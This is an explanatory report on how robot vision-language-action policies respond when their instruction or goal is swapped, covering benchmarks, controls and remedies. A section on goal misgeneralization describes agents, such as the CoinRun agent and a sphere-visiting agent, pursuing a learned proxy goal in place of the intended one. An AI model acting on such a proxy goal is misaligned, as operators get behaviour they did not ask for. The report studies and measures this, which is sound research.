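| Level | Instruction | Layout | Intent score | Tasks completed | Intent score with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Trained | Trained | 92.1% | 89.9% | 14.9% |
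| L1 | Trained | Changed | 56.0% | 49.6% | 8.0% |
| L2 | New | Trained | 38.5% | 27.2% | 14.3% |
| L3 | New | Changed | 36.1% | 22.5% | 12.0% |

L1 tests whether the robot still goes to the right object when given a trained instruction after that object has moved, so it involves no new goals. L2 and L3 use new instructions, but these mostly describe familiar actions in a new way. For instance, the robot learns to pick up "the rightmost cube", and at L2 it is told to pick up the "red cube", which is the same cube in the same place. The words "red" and "cube" both occurred in training, but never together.

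In the route scenes, L2 only rewords the instruction. "Avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab", which means the same thing because there are only two routes. π0.5's completion rate in these scenes still fell from 81.3% to zero. No level requires an action that was absent from training.

L2 is therefore a good test of interpretation. The robot has practised the required movement in the same layout, so failure is unlikely to come from lack of skill. π0.5 also probably doesn't ignore instructions in general, since it did well at L0 and badly without an instruction. In the scenes about spatial relations, it completed 98.8% of trained tasks with the instruction and 6.3% without it, about what it would get by always doing the same one of the 16 tasks. The remaining explanation is that π0.5 can't reliably interpret the new instruction, although it may also fall back on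 a default when a sentence is unfamiliar.

### What the intent score adds

Guo and colleagues divide each task into up to three stages, such as choosing an object, moving it correctly and leaving it in the right position. For each stage, the robot earns an intent score for attempting the right thing and an execution score for achieving it. A fifth of the total depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes, so a robot that places the apple and then adds a banana loses points.

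In the spatial scenes at L2, π0.5 scored 58.0% on both intent and execution, so nearly all its failures came from choosing the wrong thing. A version of π0.5 trained only on the scenes about colour, size and shape scored 75.7% on intent at L1 but 42.0% on execution, because it often chose correctly and then failed to carry out the movement.

The intent score also shows which policies can't be judged on new instructions. OpenVLA-OFT scored only 9.8% in the spatial scenes at L0, so it had not learned the original instructions, and its failures at higher levels don't show how it handles new ones. Even a policy that ignores language scores above zero, as the last column of the table shows.

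Training on more phrasings helped less here than in LIBERO. Guo and colleagues increased the number of phrasings per task from one to three and then five in the scenes about colour, size and shape. π0.5's intent score at L2 went from 31.6% to 37.8% and back to 32.0%, while at L3 it rose from 41.5% to 53.0%. Li and colleagues used 21 phrasings, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a policy trained on paraphrases of an instruction mainly learns that several sentences mean the same thing, and it may not learn what "red" means when combined with a different noun.

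A robot whose language model can describe an object evidently won't always reach for it when told to. Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about objects in these scenes correctly, while the fine-tuned language model inside π0.5 answered three correctly. Yet a policy that Guo and colleagues built on Qwen3-VL had a lower intent score at L2 than π0.5 did, 31.1% compared with 37.8%.

In a small test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 runs with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions were for different tasks than the trained ones, so some of the gap may come from task difficulty. Four of the six successes came with the instruction "pick up the blue cube". In one run where the instruction was to pick up the red cube, the robot tried to pick up the blue one, so some of those four successes may reflect a habit of picking up the blue cube regardless of the instruction.

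### Unfamiliar objects

Swaps are hardest to interpret when the new goal names an object absent from training, as in one suite of LIBERO-CF. The policies there usually did the task they had learned for the scene, much as they did when the named object was familiar. So they may have ignored the name, or they may have failed to connect it with anything in view and defaulted to the learned task.

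## Telling lack of skill from disregard of the goal

When a robot continues its usual task after a goal swap, it may have ignored the new goal, misinterpreted it or been unable to pursue it. The table lists five possible explanations for a failed swap, along with each one's predictions and a control experiment that would detect it.

| Explanation | What the agent should do after the swap | Control that would expose it |
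|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't read the goal | The same thing under every goal, apart from noise | Name every possible goal in turn from the same start, and compare with an empty goal |
| The agent misreads the goal | Pursue something that resembles the named goal, or behave erratically | State the same goal in the form used in training |
| The agent understands the goal but lacks the skill | Head for the named goal and fail to finish | Score target selection separately, and test the movement where there is nothing to choose |
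| A scene habit overrides the goal | Do the usual task, perhaps with some drift towards the named goal | Remove the object of the habit, or amplify the goal's effect on the action |
| Nothing the agent can do achieves the goal | Anything except succeed | Have a scripted controller or a different agent do the task in the same scene |

Several explanations can hold at once. A robot may have a strong habit of fetching the ketchup and also be poor at grasping the milk. Removing the ketchup would then raise its success only a little.

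### The CoinRun agent

AI safety researchers study a closely related problem called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels.

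CoinRun has no separate goal input, so moving the coin isn't a goal swap. But its training is ambiguous in the same way as training in which each scene comes with only one goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same actions in every training level, so both earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed the coin much less often.

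An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To measure how often, the researchers made the coin invisible. This baseline serves the same purpose as an empty goal in a swap test. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin still had some influence on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which rewards were nearly identical with visible and invisible coins.

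Langosco and colleagues also describe a grid of squares in which the state contains the coordinates of both the agent and its goal. This is closer to a goal swap. If the goal moves and the agent walks to the old location, it is misgeneralizing its goal. If the starting square moves and the agent gets stuck, its capabilities have failed. To separate the two cases formally, they compare two probabilities of the observed path τ:

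- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
- p_dev(τ) is its probability if a "device", a policy with no goal, produced it, averaged over such policies.

Under one definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The path to the old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, while the path that got stuck had a probability of 0.0674. The method works on a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

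### What counts as being capable

The definition above doesn't ask whether the agent could have reached the new goal. Shah and colleagues add that condition, using two terms:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of data.
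- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning.

Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their definition of capability provisional. They don't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

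In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the penalties it received. This counts as goal misgeneralization because the agent could still find its way around the obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't count because it could no longer navigate.

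A failed swap shows only that the behaviour isn't consistent with the named goal, which is one of the three conditions. If the robot smoothly completes its usual task instead, its behaviour is consistent with another goal. Neither observation shows that the robot could have achieved the named goal in that scene, even after a little tuning. Ordinary runs supply that evidence for trained pairs, but the tester has to produce it for a recombined pair or a new goal.

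### Choosing the target and finishing the task

The easiest evidence of capability to collect is a record of where the agent went. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports that most VLAs built on vision-language models had the correct intention in 80–100% of cases across several categories of unfamiliar test, but completed the tasks far less often.

A high intention score is good evidence of understanding only if the scene contains something else the policy could plausibly have chosen. Like the redirection rate, the score needs a baseline from runs without a goal.

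*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a test of SmolVLA. Five objects lay on a table, and the instruction named one to grasp. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions. In the test, each object appeared in the other two regions, so the object and region were both familiar but their combination was new.

| Share of 100 runs | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations |
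|---|---|---|
| Grasps any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ends within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
| Holds the named object at the end | 44% | 0% |

SmolVLA's hand ended near the named object in only 2% of runs, while a robot that chose one of the five regions at random would end there in about 20%. SmolVLA also became worse at grasping, but that can't explain why its hand went to the wrong region. The low rate suggests that it went to where the named object had been in training, which is an instruction shortcut. It responded to the object's name and could reach every region, but it didn't use the object's current position.

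Misreading the goal produces a different pattern of failure. *InstructMove* (2026) examined 18 runs in which π0.5 failed to reach the named object. In 15 of them, it successfully lifted another object that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a yellow lemon. The policy seems to respond to "yellow" but not to "lemon". However, the benchmark deliberately includes similar-looking objects, so random choices would also produce some of these matches. A stronger test would be to change only the colour word and check whether the policy's choice changes to match.

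A tester can also vary the difficulty of the movement and the clarity of the goal separately. When Xie and Alanwar degraded the camera images in LIBERO-Goal, completion of the named task fell by the same proportion at every level of instruction quality, as expected if the degraded images affect the robot's ability to act but not its use of the instruction. If the robot disregarded the instruction, its completion rate would hardly depend on how clear the instruction was.

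### Ruling out missing skill in advance

Some experiments check that an agent has the necessary skills before testing whether it follows the goal. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 learned to store items in a box and to put an object on a plate, using a real robot. It succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time, and also did well when the researchers gave the two instructions one after the other. When they joined both into a single instruction, its performance nearly collapsed, and it typically tried to put everything in the box. All the objects were familiar, and a policy trained with the researchers' own method could handle the joined instruction. So π0.5 had the individual skills and the task was achievable, but it couldn't interpret the longer instruction or move on from its first part.

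Another approach is to name a goal that needs almost no skill. *DeRail* trained a policy to hold still when told to "remain still", then gave it that instruction while it was reaching for a bowl. The arm moved a considerable distance over the next 100 steps. A lack of motor skill can't explain this. But the policy may not have learned to apply the instruction partway through a movement, so the result doesn't show whether it misread the instruction or kept moving out of habit.

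*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic set of controls. It tested twelve policy checkpoints trained on the unmodified demonstrations of RoboTwin 2.0. Each RoboTwin task with coloured blocks has one fixed goal, so the instruction never has to distinguish between objects. *ManipScope* adds scenes in which the instruction does have to distinguish between them. In eleven of these scenes the robot must select an object, and in 84.6% of the failures there, it moved an object it should have left alone.

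The researchers tested whether the robot's choice depended on the instruction by replaying each starting state once for every candidate object, naming a different one each time. A state counted as correct only if the robot chose the named object every time. Ten checkpoints did this on 3.9% of 1,000 states. Choosing at random would succeed on 16%; with two candidates, for example, it gets both right a quarter of the time. A robot that chooses the same object whatever the instruction never succeeds, so a policy can score below chance. An agent running GPT-6 reached 88%, so the instructions were clear and the goals achievable.

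The failure recurred when the researchers reassigned the target in the original training scenes, so the new scenes hadn't caused it. Missing skills didn't explain it either, because the policies could complete the related training tasks. The exception was π0, which almost never completed them, so the researchers left it out of the pooled results. They also left out X-VLA, which receives the name of a task instead of an instruction. In a small trial, instruction following partly recovered when an agent chose the target and the policy only carried out the movement.

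A test can also bypass the skill altogether. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model that controls a robot arm through software tools. The researchers also gave it an action that moves an object directly along a path the model specifies, without the arm. The model succeeded considerably more often with this action than with the arm. Its success rate with the action estimates how good its decisions are. This test can't work on a VLA, because a VLA outputs only movements, but it could work on an agent that chooses among separate high-level actions.

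### Removing the usual object

If a scene habit overrides the goal, removing the object of that habit should help. Fang and colleagues found that policies tested on LIBERO-CF mostly did the old task, so they repeated the CF-Spatial suite with the same instructions but without the old task's object. The last column divides completions by contacts to estimate how often the robot finished the task once it had touched the named object.

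| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the named task | Completions per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% | 62% → 79% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% | 49% → 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% | 16% → 45% |

With the old object removed, π0.5's completion rate rose by 30 points, closing about 40% of its original shortfall. Removing an object doesn't teach a policy anything, so π0.5 must already have had most of the skill it needed for those additional runs. OpenVLA-OFT gained less and still didn't touch the named object in two thirds of runs, so the old object's presence explains only part of its failure.

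But removal also leaves fewer objects to choose from and can clear the arm's path, which may be why the robots finished more often once they had made contact. With fewer objects, a policy that ignored the instruction and reached for any object would also touch the named one more often. To check for these effects, the tester could remove a different object and leave the usual one in place, and could also run the reduced scene with an empty instruction.

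An agent may have the skill even if removal doesn't help, because a habit can be tied to a place instead of an object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that was supposed to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers took the bottle away, the arm still went to its usual position and closed on empty air. A policy like this could keep reaching for the empty spot after a swap, even if it had the skill to fetch the named object.

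### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues also developed a method that leaves the scene alone and strengthens the instruction's effect on the robot's movements. Counterfactual action guidance computes two predictions from the same camera images, one with the instruction and one without, and combines them:

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

Here a_cond is the chunk of movements predicted with the instruction, a_uncond is the chunk predicted without it, and the difference is the instruction's effect. The number ω scales that effect. At ω = 0 the robot acts on the images alone, at ω = 1 it behaves as usual, and above 1 the instruction changes its movements in the same direction but by more than usual.

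Suppose the usual bowl is on the left and the bowl named in the instruction is on the right. The policy would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 4 cm to the left with it. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 6 cm to the right, which is too little to overcome the habit. Setting ω = 3 triples this shift to 18 cm, so the robot moves 8 cm to the right.

In the training-free version, the same policy makes both predictions, with a blank instruction for a_uncond. The stronger version takes a_uncond from a second policy trained on the same demonstrations without instructions. This probably gives a better estimate of the scene habit, since a blank instruction is unfamiliar input for the ordinary policy, but the second policy nearly doubles the memory needed. Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives averages over the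 four LIBERO-CF suites for no guidance, training-free guidance and guidance with a second policy, in that order.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the named task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 40.5% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 16.8% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 43.5% → 36.2% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 31.9% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 27.6% → 25.8% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% → 39.7% → 41.0% | 13.8% → 19.5% → 17.1% | 39.3% → 42.6% → 31.1% |
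| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 5.8% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 0.9% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 76.3% → 41.0% |

If a policy didn't use its instruction at all, a_cond and a_uncond would differ only by noise, and amplifying the difference wouldn't lead the arm to the named object more often. The rise from 30.8% to 40.5% for π0.5 is therefore evidence that the instruction was already shifting the arm's actions toward the named object in some runs where the arm still followed its habit. The training-free result is clearer evidence of this because it involves no new learning.

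The gains in completion are smaller. Training-free guidance cut π0.5's completions of the old task by 17.4 points but added only 3.6 points for the named task, so in many runs the robot finished neither. The robot may have lacked the skill to complete the named task, or the guidance may have spoiled its movements. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω makes the robot less accurate, and they note that guidance can't create a skill the policy doesn't have.

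Tests on a real robot show both lack of skill and disregard of the goal. π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of picking up a roll of tape and one each for a mustard bottle and a Pringles can. When asked for the Pringles, it went for the can in 8 of 10 runs and picked it up in 2. With guidance from a second policy, it went for the can every time but picked it up in only 4 runs, so the remaining failures were due to lack of skill. In the scene with three identical cups, guidance did little to change the robot's habit of going for the middle one. It still did so in 7 of 10 runs when asked for the left cup.

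The formula can be used with goals that aren't expressed in language, but it requires a prediction made without a goal. An agent that receives coordinates has no natural blank input, so it would need the version of the formula that uses a second policy. The formula also adds and subtracts movements, so for an agent that chooses among discrete actions, it would have to combine the actions' probabilities or scores instead.

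### Retraining as a test of capability

Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a direct test in which the agent is tuned briefly on the named goal to see whether it then succeeds. Hou and Zhao (2026) provide data on this in *LangGap*, although they aimed to improve the policy. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was achievable. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It failed all 260 runs in which the instruction changed the destination, for example from the plate to the stove.

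They then trained π0.5 further, on different sets of tasks.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | The same task, 10 runs | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new tasks and 1 original | The 5 new tasks, 50 runs | 0% | 28% |
| The same 5 new tasks and all 40 originals | The 5 new tasks, 50 runs | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks | The 16 new tasks, 80 runs | 26.2% | 6.2% |
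| The same 16 new tasks and all 40 originals | The 16 new tasks, 80 runs | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao's summary gives the single-task improvement as 0% to 90%, but their detailed results put the starting point at 3.75%. The training used 56 demonstrations of that one task, slightly more than the 50 that LIBERO provides for each original task. π0.5 could therefore have learned the task from the new demonstrations, much as it had learned the original ones, so the large increase doesn't show that it already had the skill.

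Single-task training also doesn't show whether the policy follows its goal. The instruction was the same in every demonstration, so the policy could ignore it and still reach 90% success. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorization. When training included five new tasks and one original task, the policy had to tell several goals apart, and success reached only 28%.

A failure after retraining can also mislead. The original π0.5 checkpoint succeeded in about a quarter of runs on 16 new tasks, but after training on those tasks, the policy succeeded in only 6.2%. A tester who saw only the lower figure might conclude that π0.5 couldn't do most of these tasks, when the training had destroyed some of its ability to do them.

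Retraining is better evidence that an agent already had a capability when it gives the agent little new to learn from. The paraphrase experiment with OpenVLA, for example, changed the sentences but added no new movements. One or two demonstrations of a goal also give better evidence than 56. To meet the definition strictly, the tester should give the same demonstrations to a second network that never learned the related tasks. If the original agent learns the named goal much faster, it already had part of the skill. The tester should also swap the goal back afterwards to check that the agent hasn't just exchanged one habit for another.

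### An order for the controls

The controls that leave the agent unchanged should come first, starting with the cheapest.

1. Confirm that the new goal reaches the agent in a form it can process, and that a scripted controller or another agent can achieve it in the same scene.
2. Test the agent on the named goal where it trained on it, if such a scene exists. If it usually fails there too, a failed swap says little about whether it follows its goal.
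3. Run the swap from matched starts. Record which target the agent goes for and which goals it completes, and repeat the runs with an empty goal as a baseline.
4. Name every available goal in turn from the same starts. If the agent does the same thing each time, it is probably not using the goal input to choose.
5. If the goal or its wording is new, state it in a form from training. If the agent then succeeds, it had misread the new form.
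6. If the agent still does the usual task, remove the object of that task, and in a separate set of runs remove a different object. A larger gain in the first case points to a scene habit.
7. Amplify the goal's effect, if the agent's design allows it. A rise in contact with the named target shows that the goal was having some effect, but no rise is inconclusive.
8. Retrain last, on as few demonstrations as possible and alongside a network without the earlier training.

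## Behaviour that changes with the goal but does not serve it

After some goal swaps, the agent does neither its old task nor the new one. Suppose an operator asks a robot to put the plate on the stove in a scene where it usually opens a drawer, and it puts the bowl on the stove. Only the goal input changed, so if this happens more often than chance would explain, the agent doesn't ignore that input, even though it fails to do what the operator asked. The invented policy C behaved this way. Two studies from autumn 2026 recorded what real policies do in this situation.

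### What π0.5 does instead

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* classified 381 runs of π0.5 on LIBERO. In 312 of them, the researchers altered the instruction, for example by changing the verb, the object or the destination. In the other 69, all from LIBERO-Object, they kept the instruction and moved objects. An annotator compared each run with the scene's original task, the task required by the altered instruction or scene, and the other tasks in the demonstrations.

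| Suite | Runs | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of trained tasks | Changed task, fully or nearly | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object (only the scene changed) | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the runs, π0.5 did something familiar, which could be the original task, another trained task or a mixture. It followed or nearly followed the change in 27%, and its movements became incoherent in 4%. The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose. A familiar movement can still be valid after two of them, a 10-centimetre shift of the target and a new description of where the bowl stands. Without those two changes, the share of familiar behaviour is 87% of 291 runs.

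Most of the altered instructions give new goals that no demonstration showed. The results are therefore compatible with π0.5's redirection rates of 86–97% in LIBERO-Goal, where each swap named one of the ten trained tasks.

The labels rest on human judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs. The two annotators agreed on whether a run followed a familiar behaviour in 91% of cases, with a Cohen's κ of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The seven detailed labels, which also separate exact matches from approximate ones, were less reliable, with 74% agreement and a κ of 0.61. A program also compared the paths of the gripper and objects in 99 Goal runs with the demonstrations. In 87 of them, the closest demonstration came from the task the annotator had identified.

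GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly in the same 381 tests. It did something familiar in 73% of them, followed the change in 14% and moved incoherently in 13%. In the Goal suite, it followed the change in only one of 120 runs.

### Keeping the old task and recalling another

If a policy keeps doing the old task after the goal changes, it may be ignoring language. A switch to another trained task is harder to explain that way, and in LIBERO-Goal, how often policies switched depended on how much of the instruction had changed.

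| Change to the Goal instruction | Runs | Keeps the original task | Does another trained task | Follows the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |

The larger changes mostly led π0.5 to do another trained task, as if it had matched the altered instruction to the closest one from training. Similar wording explains only part of this. In 22 of 45 runs that switched tasks, the robot did the task whose instruction, among the ten trained ones, was most similar in wording to the altered instruction. Chance would give four or five.

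Switches were rare in the other suites. When the instruction named a new destination in LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 kept to the original placement in all 30 runs.

Changing the goal partway through a run can also make the robot drift towards a task that is neither the original one nor the new one, as sometimes happened in *DeRail*. The paper suggests that the gripper's position triggers this. In demonstrations, a gripper close to an object almost always goes on to grasp it, so the view alone can prompt the robot to do the same.

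The remedy finds the tasks whose demonstrations pass near the gripper's current position. It then computes what the policy would do under each of those tasks' instructions and pushes the movement in the opposite direction. On tasks from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with a drawer, a slider and coloured blocks, this raised π0.5's success after mid-run changes from 5.8% to 54.6% in one range of switching times. The method involves no training, so π0.5 must already have had the skills for about half of the runs.

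### Going where the object used to be

An agent can also respond to an object's name by going to the wrong place. Some of the 69 LIBERO-Object runs suggest this, but they don't show whether the name or the scene led the arm there. If the milk and the ketchup change places and the instruction still names the milk, the milk's old place is both where the scene's usual task leads and where the word "milk" led in training.

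Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these two explanations by keeping the scene fixed and requesting a different object. They chose five LIBERO-Object scenes in which the requested object was neither where the scene's usual target stood nor where it had been in its own demonstrations, so the place where the gripper first closed showed what the policy was following. They tested six policies, including π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, and TurboVLA, a VLA designed for speed.

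| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA took the scene shortcut, while the three π models took the instruction shortcut. The π models changed where they went when the instruction named a different object, but they went to the place they had learned to associate with that name, even though it now held something else.

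Almost no run reached the requested object, so the redirection rate would be close to zero for all six policies. But π0's reliance share would be close to 100%, because π0 never went to the usual place.

The same model can take different shortcuts in different experiments. SmolVLA mostly followed the scene here, but in the experiment by Emukpere and colleagues it went to regions where the named object had appeared in training. In LIBERO-Goal, it usually completed the named task.

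### Two places for ten objects

LIBERO-Object makes the two shortcuts easy to confuse because its ten targets occupy only two places in training, five in the centre and five in the corner. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) used "pick up the cream cheese" for all the centre tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all the corner tasks. π0 still fetched the scene's usual target in 94% of runs, compared with 98% under the correct instructions and 28% under blank ones, so it needed the instruction only to choose between the two places. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99%, which is less informative because it hardly needs an instruction in this suite.

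Li also tested 20 tasks that combine parts of trained ones, such as putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of runs when given the new instruction, and in 69% when given the instruction for one trained task and then, partway through, the instruction for another. It could make most of the movements these tasks require, but it usually didn't combine them when given the new instruction.

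The shared places also complicate earlier evidence of the scene shortcut. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that policies did the original task in nearly all runs after the goal changed. In one example, a policy picked up the alphabet soup when asked for the butter. The two stood in the same place in their demonstrations, so the policy could have reached the soup by going to the butter's training place. In another example, the policy picked up the butter when asked for the tomato sauce. That run is evidence of the scene shortcut, because the butter and the sauce have different training places.

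Shared places don't explain all the results from π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for either the named item or the usual one in 99.5% of their simulated runs. If it had recalled places as consistently as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it should sometimes have ended at a third item. The choice of requests or checkpoint may explain the difference.

### Why the object has to move

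If the newly requested object stands where it stood in training, a policy may reach it by recalling that position rather than by looking for the object. In one of LIBERO-PRO's ten altered requests for LIBERO-Object, the instruction at the cream cheese table asks for the alphabet soup, which stands in its usual training place. Zhang and colleagues found that π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 completed this task in 94–98% of runs. In the other nine scenes, π0 and π0-FAST never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 8% of runs. A tester who tried only the soup request would have concluded that all three policies follow the instruction.

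Most of the 11.0% that π0.5 scored on these requests in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* could therefore be recall too.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, the five policies other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 runs and never on the requested object. π0.5 closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 runs and on the requested object in 42. Some of those 42 may also be recall of a trained position, because in 14 of them the object had moved to the suite's other training position. Moving the object tests whether a policy tracks it, but finding out whether the remembered position comes from the scene or the instruction requires swapping the instruction in an unchanged scene.

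The distance also matters. In LIBERO-Goal, the researchers moved the bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle to new places and left the old ones empty.

| First closes on the moved object | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Moving the object a short distance may not expose recall, because the policy can correct its movement once the object is near the gripper. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports nine runs in which π0.5 made this correction for the wrong object. The researchers put another item in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres, and π0.5 followed it and picked it up every time. The policy could see where the item was and wasn't replaying a fixed path, but it had still chosen the item by its location.

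Moving objects also changes what we can conclude from earlier LIBERO-Goal results. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, where objects stayed close to their trained positions, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 checkpoint completed the named task in 96.0% of swaps. In LIBERO-PRO runs with exchanged positions, the official checkpoint succeeded 2.2% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates recall, because a task can be hard to complete after an exchange for other reasons. For example, π0.5 went first to the right target in 75.8% of such runs in the Goal suite but completed only 33.2%.

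Similar gaps appear across the benchmark. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, π0.5 averaged 96% on reworded instructions and 87% on objects with a new appearance, but 27% after positions changed and 26% after the requested task changed. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports 92.0%, 80.2%, 22.2% and 25.1% for the same four changes, from a separate set of 8,000 runs. A policy that cannot choose a different movement can therefore still score well on changes that leave the trained movement valid.

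### Training one instruction in several scenes

If each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, a policy can fit the demonstrations by recalling the movement that goes with each instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that language may serve mainly to identify the task, because the instruction stays the same throughout a demonstration while the robot's movements change.

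*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested a remedy called equivariant counterfactual training. For LIBERO, the researchers mirrored the scene of a recorded demonstration, mirrored the gripper's path, replayed it in the simulator and kept the attempts that succeeded. The instruction stayed the same, so one sentence now required a reach to the left in one scene and to the right in another. A second part of the method trains on the original and its counterpart in the same update, minimising

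L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

where L is the ordinary imitation loss, ℓ is the shared instruction, s and s′ are the two scenes, and a and a′ are the movements they require. The table gives π0.5's success after LIBERO-PRO exchanged positions, averaged over three training runs with equal numbers of steps.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
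| With transformed demonstrations | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| With transformed demonstrations in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

The full method raised the average from 36% to 59%, mostly because of the added demonstrations. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks stayed at 93–99%. None of the transformed layouts closely matched a test layout, so the policy hadn't simply trained on the test layouts.

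The researchers then trained π0.5 to put one of four objects in a box using a real UR5e arm. They trained each main model on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or split among four mirrored layouts.

| Successful runs on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
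| Two cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

Some of the gain at new positions may be skill, since the model trained on one layout had never practised reaching to other parts of the table. Exchanging the cans gives better evidence about recall, because that model had practised reaching to both places and picking up both cans, yet it usually failed after the exchange. For this test, the researchers trained separate versions of the other two models without the layout that matched the exchange.

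### What the remedy implies about the cause

These results suggest that recall comes largely from a lack of variety in the demonstrations. Using all the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them didn't help, and success on changed positions and requests stayed at least 34 points below ordinary success. Further reinforcement learning in the original scenes changed the standard model's scores on these tests by less than four points.

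The improvement also depended on what the new demonstrations varied. The researchers repeated some of the altered-instruction tests in LIBERO-Spatial. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs before the new training and in 3 afterwards. When the instruction named a new object, it usually moved the bowl both before and after the training. Every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so the transformed demonstrations never required the policy to use that word.

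Pairing the same instruction with different movements helps only if the policy can see which movement the scene requires. In an early trial on LIBERO-Object, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back. This changed the required movements but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Left-to-right mirroring didn't cause this problem.

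CALVIN needed no new demonstrations, because its recordings already show the same instructions in scenes with different layouts. Pairing those recordings raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

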